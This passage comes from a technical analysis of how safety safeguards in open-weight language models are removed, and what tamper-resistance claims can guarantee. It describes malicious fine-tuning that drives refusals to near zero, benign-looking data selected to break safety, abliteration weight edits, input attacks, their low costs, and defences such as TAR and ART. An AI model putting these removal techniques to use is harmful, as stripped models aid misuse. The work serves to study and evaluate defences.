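Even long tests use far less than this budget. The 300-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $26 at the assumed price, and one percent of that model's pretraining budget would pay for 18 such attacks. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. To make removal cost $10,000, a safeguard on the *Deep Ignorance* model would have to withstand an attack almost 400 times as long as the 300-million-token one.

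Most defences don't last nearly that long. Casper and colleagues report that the best safeguards added after pretraining resist only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them, although developers often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. With the batches Zloczower and colleagues used, 500 steps would cost about 8 cents.

### Is every finite budget arbitrary?

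These figures suggest an argument against any claim that rests on a fixed budget:

1. The attacker chooses the budget after release, so resistance to 500 steps gives no assurance about 5,000.
2. An unlimited budget includes training a new model without safeguards.
3. No safeguard therefore resists every budget.
4. A claim of resistance must therefore compare the cost of an attack with the cost of the attacker's alternatives.

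With open weights, the attacker chooses the budget. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and colleagues, who doubted that many realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The attacker is still limited by how much they can spend, which a defender can estimate. When a company keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, the company can set the budget itself by capping the number of steps and examples.

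An attacker with an unlimited budget could train a new model, so the worst case is the same whatever the defender releases. No safeguard can force an attacker to spend more than training a new model would require, but safeguards that fall short of that limit can still be valuable. One that took 90% of the pretraining budget to remove would stop almost everyone, though not an attacker with a larger budget.

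The ceiling on the attacker's budget may be well below the cost of pretraining, because an attacker may need skills in only one of the many subjects that pretraining covers. An attacker may also be able to start from another open-weight model that lacks the safeguard, which is much cheaper than starting from random weights.

#### Comparing attacks with alternatives

The last step of the argument doesn't strictly follow. If no safeguard resists every budget, a claim has to state a finite one, but the defender could choose it in several ways. Comparing costs is a good way to choose it when the attacker is determined and will take the cheapest route. Let $C_{\text{attack}}(\theta)$ be the cost of the cheapest successful attack on the release, and $C_{\text{alt}}$ the cost of the cheapest other way to get an equally harmful and capable model. The release makes a difference to an attacker with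 budget $B$ if

$$C_{\text{attack}}(\theta)\;\le\;B\;<\;C_{\text{alt}}$$

Let $C_{\text{attack}}$ be the cost of removing the safeguard, and $C_{\text{alt}}$ the cost of getting a comparable model without the safeguard some other way. Attackers with less than $C_{\text{attack}}$ can't remove the safeguard, and those with more than $C_{\text{alt}}$ could get such a model anyway. A perfect safeguard would raise $C_{\text{attack}}$ to $C_{\text{alt}}$, so that no attacker gains anything from the release.

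Suppose that removing the safeguard from the 8-billion-weight model costs $0.54, and that the only alternative is to pretrain a similar model for $1.5 million. Releasing the model then helps everyone with a budget between those amounts. A defence that doubles the recovery time raises the lower amount to $1.08, which excludes almost nobody, though the defence would look impressive in a report that counted only training steps.

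One problem with this comparison is that alternatives change as developers release more models. If a similar model without safeguards is already available, $C_{\text{alt}}$ is close to zero and a new release appears to add no risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up, even if each release looks acceptable on its own. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on how much harm an attacked model could do.

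The cost of the attack may also be a small part of the attacker's total costs. Someone who needs $100,000 of laboratory equipment is unlikely to give up because removing a safeguard costs another $1,000.

#### Falling costs

A budget in dollars needs a date, because released weights stay the same while computing gets cheaper. If computing became three times cheaper every year, an attack that cost 10,000 dollars at release would cost about 370 dollars three years later. Pretraining would become cheaper by the same proportion, so the attack's cost as a fraction of the pretraining cost wouldn't change, but more people could afford the attack.

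Better training methods can change that share. More efficient pretraining makes it cheaper to train a new model, so a safeguard can lose value even if removing it is as hard as before. More efficient fine-tuning makes the attack cheaper and may not change the cost of the alternatives. A defender who wants protection for three years has to allow for both, and both are hard to predict.

#### Attackers with AI agents

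Some threat models exclude people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model. This exclusion is harder to justify when AI agents can write training code, find errors and test different settings. An attacker can then pay for computation instead of an engineer's time. At the assumed price, 100 runs like those of Zloczower and colleagues would take 18 hours on one processor and cost 54 dollars, plus the cost of running the agent.

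An attacker with an AI agent can make many attempts with little effort, so a limit on the length of each run is a poor measure of the attacker's budget. The total amount of computation across all attempts is a better measure. Agents help less when the attacker needs data that nobody has made public.

#### Casual misuse

A developer might only want to deter people who would misuse a model if it were easy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but highly motivated attackers remain a concern. This seems to justify a small budget for modeling casual misuse and a larger one for modeling highly motivated attackers.

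But the two groups are connected. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who may use a released model:

- ordinary users, who don't change the weights but may use published tools to get around safeguards;
- skilled developers, who have a single machine and can use LoRA;
- professional teams, who can fine-tune all the weights;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to those of a model developer.

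Ordinary users can download a model that someone else has altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. If a safeguard withstands only a casual user's budget, it protects against casual misuse only until someone with a larger budget shares an altered copy. The attacker should therefore be given the budget of the most capable person willing to share one.

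Small budgets are more useful for studying accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Nobody is extending the run to defeat the safeguard, so a test can use the training lengths and learning rates common in ordinary fine-tuning.

### What do developers and regulators ask for?

As OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues removed the model's safeguards and measured how dangerous it could become, rather than trying to show that the safeguards would last. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. It requires a large budget because the aim is to find the worst outcome, and a weak attack would make the model look safer than it is.

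The assumed attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialized data and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs. The attacker can spend a large amount on computation (for example, seven figures in US dollars) but can't train a comparable model from scratch. The threat model therefore covers only attackers for whom the released weights make a difference.

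Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model could keep its general capabilities. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields, using specialist data and a web browser for biology and 264 hacking challenges for cybersecurity.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked model beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The cybersecurity training made little difference, partly because the original model had never refused those tasks. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of dangerous capability. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what the most capable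 models could do. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the added risk, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. But the study may underestimate that model's absolute risk, because OpenAI used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not try additional pretraining to restore material it had filtered out. The comparison also depends on the models available in 2025, so it can't show whether a more capable model would be safe to release now.

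METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted (METR, 2025). One urgent recommendation was to state what computation, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have, and OpenAI did so in the published paper. METR was not asked to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. This gap is significant because others could misuse the start-up's model without repeating the retraining.

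METR also found that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a "High" rating. The company said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore know roughly how strong the assumed attacker was, but not what result would have stopped the release.

Few other developers have published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language and multimodal model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported tests in which it tampered with its model before release, and none of the ten organizations mentioned training for tamper resistance. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it, but outsiders can't check unpublished threat models.

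The European Union's Code of Practice describes the attacker but gives no figure for the budget. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the requirements of the EU AI Act. Those requirements took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must bring out a model's capabilities using at least state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, that match what potential misusers could do. The code also asks for safeguards that are robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer distributes the model.

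This standard implies a large budget for open-weight models, because anyone who can download them could misuse them. But it leaves each developer to decide which misusers are realistic and how much they could spend. Two developers could both say they had met the standard after giving their attackers very different amounts of computation.

Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, treat testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing an open-weight model. They recommend judging the model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it. They also argue that a capability level acceptable in a hosted model may be too high for an open-weight one.

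When the risk is tolerable only with additional safeguards, they recommend restricted or staged release. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI then widened access and offered it as a hosted service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until then, outside attackers had no weights to fine-tune, and Z.AI could still change the model.

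## Which attackers do these three models leave out?

In all three threat models (a bounded weight change, a simulated training run and a training budget), the attacker holds the model's weights and trains them to remove a safeguard. These threat models leave out customers of a fine-tuning service, who never hold the weights, and attackers who hold the weights but don't need to train them.

### Fine-tuning as a service

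A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights on its own servers. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the company's interface. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual threat model. The customer chooses the data, a share $p$ of which is harmful. The company can filter the data, and it alone controls the training procedure and its settings, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training.

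The attack set is then a set of datasets. If $T(\theta,D)$ is the model that the company's procedure produces from weights $\theta$ and dataset $D$, and the company accepts at most $n$ examples, the set is

$$A_{n,p}=\{\,\theta\mapsto T(\theta,D)\;:\;|D|\le n,\ \text{harmful share of } D\le p\,\}$$

The attacker looks for the most damaging dataset within these limits. Huang and colleagues compare who controls each stage in the two settings:

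| Stage | Fine-tuning service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety training | Company | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Customer supplies data, company does the rest | Attacker |
| Deployment | Company | Attacker |
| Use | Customer | Attacker |

Assuming a restricted set of attacks is justified for a service, because the company can enforce the restriction, but for released weights it is only a guess about what attackers will do.

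The company can also act after the attacker does, because it sees the dataset before training and can test the finished model before the customer uses it. In the first section's example of two attacks and two releases, a company that recognized the attack could choose the release that stops it, but recognizing the attack is the hard part. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), layered checks can catch openly harmful data, but a small share of harmful data mixed into harmless data can get past moderation.

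Threat models for services differ in how much they let the customer control. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), the attacker can also set the learning rate, so the attack set has to include every rate the company offers. *Antibody* (2026) assumes a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, and *Surgery* (2026) adds that the company can't tell them apart. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) allows an entirely harmful dataset. Its defence adds the company's own safety objectives to the training run, and an attacker who runs the training would leave them out. Even a defence that withstands fully harmful data in a service may therefore give no protection to released weights.

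Datasets of the same size and harmful share can also differ in how dangerous they are. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The score was 1.18 before fine-tuning and 1.13 after training on 100 random examples from a harmless instruction dataset. When they chose the 100 examples they expected to weaken refusals most from the same dataset, the score was 3.47, almost as high as the 3.55 that openly harmful data produced. Both harmless datasets have $n=100$ and $p=0$. A company that removes every harmful example and then tests its service with random customer data would miss this attack.

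### Defences judged in another setting

Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences, at least four of which (Vaccine, VAA, Booster and CTRAP) come from research on fine-tuning services. *CTRAP*, for example, describes an attacker who uploads a harmful or partly harmful dataset to a company that trains and hosts the model. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that some methods have this origin, and consider only the parts that a developer can apply before releasing the weights. For *Antibody*, that leaves out the stage in which the company changes how much each example counts while training on the customer's data.

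Zloczower and colleagues used attacks of 3,375 steps on purely harmful data, so their results don't refute a claim about a service that limits training to a few hundred steps on data that is 10% harmful. Huang and colleagues, whose group developed Vaccine and Booster, are themselves pessimistic about defending released weights, because pretraining exposes models to so much harmful material.

### When nobody is attacking

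Customers can also weaken a safeguard by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, harmless datasets made models less safe, though less so than training on harmful data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same after fine-tuning Llama-2 and Mistral models on mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger effect in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, two of which had first received extra training to refuse. The table gives the share of harmful requests each version answered.

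| Extra safety examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, all weights | 100 harmless examples, LoRA | 5,000 harmless examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

The runs that trained all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 steps, with five passes in batches of 20. But in the version with 256 safety examples, this training cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 66.5% to 52.5%, a loss that a careful user would notice. With LoRA, accuracy stayed at about 67%.

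Guan and colleagues saw no increase in harmfulness after training on 100 random examples from the same instruction dataset, Alpaca. The two teams used different models and measures, so the danger of fine-tuning on harmless data depends on more than the data itself.

Ordinary users aren't trying to choose the most damaging run, so the probability methods of robust optimization apply again. A developer can sample datasets and settings that these users choose, and estimate how often the safeguard fails. Honest customers also have no reason to object to extra safety training, which an attacker with the weights would skip. Guo and colleagues fully restored refusals by training on 10 safety examples after a 100-example run, or on 50 after a 5,000-example run.

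Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering by intent, which a company can't observe. The examples selected for Guan and colleagues' attack contain nothing harmful and could come from an honest customer. Testing the model after fine-tuning catches the damage whether or not it was intended.

### Attacks that need no training

Harmless examples don't teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so the models that Guo and colleagues trained must already have had that ability. Further tests supported this. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for starting its answer with a refusal. The fine-tuned model's earlier layers still showed signs of refusal, but the tendency to comply had become stronger. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly connects the model's recognition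 of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning breaks this connection.

An attacker may be able to break a safeguard without training the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two well-known attacks that compute no gradients. One, called abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals. The other changes only the text the model receives. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts.

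| Safeguard | No attack | Changed input | Direct edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM, which links harmful training to a loss of capability, gave little protection because the attacker edited the model directly and did no harmful training. The edit lowered the SEAM model's score on a general-knowledge test by only 1.5 percentage points. TAR protected much better, even though Kuo and colleagues had simulated only 4 to 16 attack steps when training it. However, the TAR model scored 47.4% on the same test, compared with 68.0% for the original model.

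The figures for the direct edit assume a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version worked. When they chose a single version in advance using other prompts, it succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR, the latter barely more than with no attack. But someone who holds the weights can try several versions and keep whichever answer is useful. The results for TAR are less certain on HarmBench, another set of prompts, where the paper gives a success rate of 33% in one place and 77% in another for what appears to be the same test.

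*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that similar attacks substantially increased harmful answers from three other open-weight models. One had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had safety built into its pretraining. The paper recommends testing models against changes to prompts, internal activations and weights before release.

#### The hidden assumption

Defences against fine-tuning are designed for an attacker who has to teach the model harmful behaviour, or reteach it after safety training. Kuo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often only removes the refusal, because the model already learned the harmful content during pretraining. If so, a defence that slows this teaching hinders only one way of reaching that content.

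Suppose that $A$ is a set of fine-tuning attacks and $E$ a set of direct edits and changed inputs. Recovery time depends on the fastest attack, so

$$\tau(A\cup E)=\min\{\tau(A),\,\tau(E)\}$$

Attacks in $E$ take no training steps. If one of them brings the harmful loss down to the threshold, $\tau(E)$ is zero, and so is the recovery time for the combined set, even if fine-tuning would take 10,000 steps. Likewise, raising the cost of fine-tuning from 54 cents to $10,000 makes no difference to an attacker who can get the same result with a cheap edit.

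A larger ball may include the direct edit, but it doesn't cover an attack through the input, which leaves the weights unchanged. To cover that attack, the defender has to change the measure of harm to include the worst input as well as the worst weights.

#### Refusals and removed knowledge

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge doesn't have this weakness, because no edit or prompt can bring out information that isn't in the weights. The attacker has to supply it through training or in the prompt. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge.

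Unlearning often fails to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights. Fan and colleagues restored much of this knowledge in an unlearned model by fine-tuning it on 20 examples, far too few to teach the subject from scratch. Most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights, where other attacks might also recover it. Filtering the pretraining data is more likely to keep it out.

Removal also does not guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues point out that two models can reveal the same information but respond differently to training. A filtered model may have learned related skills that help it relearn the missing material. Conversely, the unfiltered model that they rescaled became slower to fine-tune but kept its hazardous knowledge. A developer therefore has to test separately whether a model has hazardous knowledge and how quickly it can be fine-tuned.

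Removal is also impractical for many kinds of misuse. A model that can write a persuasive business letter can also write a fraudulent one, and a developer can't remove the second ability without damaging the first. For such misuse, refusal may be the only safeguard available inside the model.

### ART: training against the direct edit

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the direct edit during training, as TAR does with fine-tuning. ART applies several versions of the edit to the current model and selects the one that lowers the harmful loss most, whereas TAR averages over its simulated attacks. ART then updates the unedited weights to raise that loss, using the same straight-through approximation as TAR. A developer can use ART alone or add it to another defence.

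| Safeguard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success of fine-tuning | Success of direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

(A different automatic judge scored these attacks, so the rates are not comparable with those in the previous table.)

ART cut the direct edit's success rate by 34 percentage points but had no effect on the fine-tuning attack. Combining it with TAR lowered both rates, which suggests that a defender can protect against more attacks by training against several kinds. But the direct edit still worked on two thirds of requests. The fine-tuning attack was also mild for an attack on released weights. It used 1,000 examples, only 10% of them harmful, a mixture borrowed from research on fine-tuning services.

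On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART lowered the direct edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to TAR instead reduced mistaken refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retested ART on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using four kinds of direct edit and one input attack. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines safety under attack with the quality of the model's answers and its remaining capability. ART averaged 0.556, against 0.469 for the undefended models, but scored lower than no defence on two of the eight. They tested ART alone, although Kuo and colleagues present it partly as an addition to other defences.

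The paper's own method, INSEP, averaged 0.799. It trains the model to make the information an attacker needs to construct the edit harder to extract. The evaluation did not include attackers who optimize the edit against the defended model, so the score may overstate how well INSEP would do against someone who studies it.

### Can a claim cover fine-tuning alone?

A developer could fairly reply that a defence was meant only to stop fine-tuning, provided the claim states that scope. TAR reduced the success of one fine-tuning attack from 76.6% to 50.4%, which remains true even though a direct edit succeeded 83% of the time. By contrast, Brugere and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker the weights and unlimited computation but explicitly excludes harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat.

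Narrow claims are also useful to other researchers. Kuo and colleagues could combine TAR with ART because they had measured how each performed against each attack. Customers of a fine-tuning service can't edit the weights, so a claim about training covers most of what they can do. The company still has to deal with harmful prompts, but it can monitor those itself.

Resistance to fine-tuning alone doesn't establish that an open-weight model is safe to release, or justify calling it tamper-resistant without qualification. Casper and colleagues also count steering (changing a model's activations while it runs), editing, and pruning (deleting weights) as tampering. How much the public can learn from a claim about fine-tuning alone depends on whether fine-tuning is the attacker's easiest option. It may well be when the weights lack the knowledge the attacker wants. When the model has the knowledge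 but refuses to share it, a direct edit may be easier, and resistance to fine-tuning is then weak evidence that the model is hard to misuse.

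## When does protection against one set of attacks extend to another?

A defender who has trained a model against small weight changes, or against 64-step simulated attacks, hopes that the safeguard will also survive attacks outside that set. Let $S$ be the set of weight changes that the defence covers, $T$ the set that a new attacker can reach, and $h$ the most harm the defender will accept. Inside $S$ the defender has achieved

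$$\max_{\delta\in S} H(\theta+\delta)\le h$$

and the protection extends if the same inequality holds for $T$. There are four ways to argue that it does. $T$ may lie inside $S$ (inclusion). Harm may rise slowly enough outside $S$ (slack). If the two sets use different measures of size, the defender can convert one into the other (norm conversion). Or the defender can add $T$ to the training (a union of sets).

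Researchers have studied the same problem for years in image classifiers, where the attacker alters the image instead of the weights. An input altered to cause a mistake is called an adversarial example. Most of this research limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

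### Inclusion

If every change in $T$ is also in $S$, protection against $S$ extends to $T$, because the worst loss over $T$ can't exceed the worst loss over $S$. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) calls such an attacker "foreseen". An unforeseen attacker can make every change in $S$ and others too, so the worst loss is at least as high as the defender measured, and could be much higher.

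The proof is trivial, but it is hard to show that real attackers stay inside $S$. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised this objection to research on images. More than fifty papers assumed that the attacker is given a random image and can change it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. A popular motivation was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead. The norm ball also excludes some subtle changes, such as shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which is hard to see but is a large change in any of these norms for most images.

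Inclusion also requires the defender to know the true maximum over $S$, but tests give only the worst result anyone found. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so the search for attacks must have been incomplete. They cite three studies that together found 18 defences to be less robust than first reported. A fine-tuning test has the same fault if the model turns out less harmful when the attacker is allowed 5,000 steps than when allowed 500, since the attacker could have stopped at step 500 and kept that model.

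### Slack

Protection can reach beyond $S$ if the worst harm inside it is comfortably below the limit. Suppose that moving the weights by one unit of distance never changes the harm by more than $K$, which is called a Lipschitz constant. Then for any change $\delta$,

$$H(\theta+\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta'\in S}H(\theta+\delta')+K\cdot\text{dist}(\delta,S)$$

The proof compares $\delta$ with the nearest point of $S$. The harm at that point is at most the maximum over $S$, and moving from there to $\delta$ adds at most $K$ times the distance between them. If the maximum harm over $S$ is 0.1, the limit is 0.3, and $K$ is 0.02, the protection extends 10 units beyond $S$. The comprehensive robust counterpart has a similar bound, but there the planner chooses the sensitivity and restricts the decision to match it, whereas here the defender has to discover $K$.

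Establishing $K$ is very difficult for a large network. The bound must hold everywhere between $S$ and the attacks in question, including any short steep stretch, but measuring slopes at sample points only shows that $K$ is at least as large as the steepest slope found.

The guaranteed region around the released model also has to end before it reaches the harmful model from before unlearning, however carefully the defender estimates $K$. Harm exceeds the limit at that earlier model, so any valid $K$ must be large enough to allow harm to rise that much over the distance between the two models.

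Dai and colleagues derived a related bound for images. They follow a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before choosing a class. The variation $V(S)$ is the greatest distance between the features of any two altered versions of an image in $S$, averaged over images. The loss under $T$ then exceeds the loss under $S$ by at most

$$\rho\,\sigma\,V(T)$$

where $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are Lipschitz constants of the loss and of the final classifier. A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't measure $V(T)$, so the argument also needs an expansion function, which limits $V(T)$ in terms of $V(S)$. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists between norm balls if the features are linear and don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. If $S$ contains only the unaltered image, $V(S)$ is always zero and gives no information about $V(T)$.

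They then added a penalty on $V(S)$ when training a network on CIFAR-10 using $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5. The penalty raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could also warp the image slightly, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%. Accuracy was still only 11.8% when the attacker could choose among all the attack types tested. They also measured 315 saved versions of their networks for each of two training norms, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound $V(T)$. But they acknowledge that the bounds can be loose and that an expansion function may not exist for neural networks in general.

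A mismatch in radius alone may be easier to handle than a new type of attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network on a range of radii and gives it the assumed radius as a setting. On CIFAR-10, this network had higher average accuracy at mismatched radii than networks each trained for a single radius.

### Converting between norms

If $S$ and $T$ are balls in different norms, a defender can calculate whether one contains the other. When no entry of a vector with $d$ entries exceeds $\epsilon$, its squared length is a sum of $d$ terms of at most $\epsilon^2$ each, so its length is at most $\sqrt d\,\epsilon$. No single entry can exceed the length of the whole vector either. Together these give

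$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Protection against every change of Euclidean length up to $\rho$ also covers an attacker who changes each entry by at most $\rho/\sqrt d$. The factor $\sqrt d$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 89,000 for a model with 8 billion weights. For a model that large, the radius of 0.01 used for SAM-unlearning covers changes of up to about 0.0000001 per weight, far smaller than the change a single Adam step makes.

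Converting in the other direction loses just as much. A proof that a model survives any change of up to 0.0005 per weight covers some changes with a Euclidean length of 45, but the largest Euclidean ball it covers has a radius of only 0.0005. Converting between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ loses even more, because the factor is $d$ rather than $\sqrt{d}$.

No better inequality exists for arbitrary changes, since a change spread evenly over all the weights reaches one extreme and a change to a single weight reaches the other. But a defender can do better if the attacker's changes have low rank. For a matrix of rank $r$, the Euclidean length is at most $\sqrt r$ times the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. For a rank-8 LoRA correction, $\sqrt r$ is about 2.8, compared with as much as 64 for an arbitrary change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This helps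 only against attackers who use LoRA, and an attacker who has the weights can use other methods.

Protection in two norms together can also guarantee more protection in a third norm than either gives alone. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) derives the size of this guarantee. Suppose a classifier with 3,072 inputs is safe against changes with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of up to 1 and against changes with an $\ell_1$ norm of up to 49. It is then guaranteed to be safe against changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.32, or up to 7 if the classifier is affine (a linear function plus a constant).

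An affine classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls both lie on the same side of it, so does their convex hull, which is made up of all the line segments between them. The largest $\ell_2$ ball inside the hull has radius $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ when $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is a whole number, where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ are the radii of the two balls. This radius doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With 8 billion dimensions, the general guarantee would fall from 1.32 to barely above 1, but the affine classifier's would still be 7.

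### Why the linear argument fails for neural networks

For a linear constraint, a planner can calculate which deviations outside the set a decision survives. A decision $x$ with safety margin $M$ survives a deviation $\zeta$ if and only if $\zeta^\top x\le M$, which is how the workshop planner could tell that six overruns would fit. A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its values inside the set determine its values outside.

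The harm a model can do has no such regularity. Take the earlier model with two weights and output $abx$, which is harmful when $ab=1$, and suppose the defender releases it at $(0,0)$. Changing either $a$ or $b$ alone to 2 leaves the output at zero. Halfway between these two changes is $(1,1)$, where $ab=1$ and the model is fully harmful. A defender who tested only the two changes would find nothing wrong.

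If harm were a convex function of the weights, it could never be higher between two points than at the higher of the two. But this would limit harm only within the convex hull of the protected points. Outside the hull, harm could still rise arbitrarily steeply.

Croce and Hein partly avoid the problem for image classifiers. A network built from simple threshold units divides the space of possible images into regions and is affine within each one. Their training method pushes the borders of these regions away from the training images, so that the hull argument holds over a larger area. The method produced the first networks with useful proved protection in all three norms at once. Extending it to fine-tuning attacks would be difficult because, even in such a network, the weights of successive layers multiply one another, as $a$ and $b$ do, so the output is not affine in all the weights together.

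### Training against a union of attacks

The remaining way to extend protection is to train against the new attacks as well. For two sets,

$$\max_{\delta\in S_1\cup S_2}H(\theta+\delta)=\max\Big\{\max_{\delta\in S_1}H(\theta+\delta),\ \max_{\delta\in S_2}H(\theta+\delta)\Big\}$$

so a release that holds against the worst attack in each set also holds against the worst attack in the union. But the same release has to survive both sets, and there may be no such release.

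Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, constructed a classification task in which protection against one attack leaves a classifier open to another. One feature of the input is a strong clue to the right answer, and many others are weak clues. An $\ell_1$ attacker can change the strong feature completely, which defeats a classifier that relies on it. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift all the weak features slightly, which defeats a classifier that relies on those instead. They proved that, at the attack radii they chose, no classifier has an average error below 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

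The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 71.0% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and one trained only against $\ell_1$ attacks classified 66.2% correctly under $\ell_1$ attacks. If there were no conflict, a single network could reach 66.2% against an attacker who chooses between the two. Tramèr and Boneh's best network reached 61.1%, after they trained it on whichever attack did more damage to each image.

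*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) improved the search for the worst attack. Earlier methods ran a separate attack for each norm. The paper's method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single attack by trying a move in each norm at every step and keeping the one that raises the loss most. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$ on pixel values between 0 and 1.

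| Training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of three separate attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
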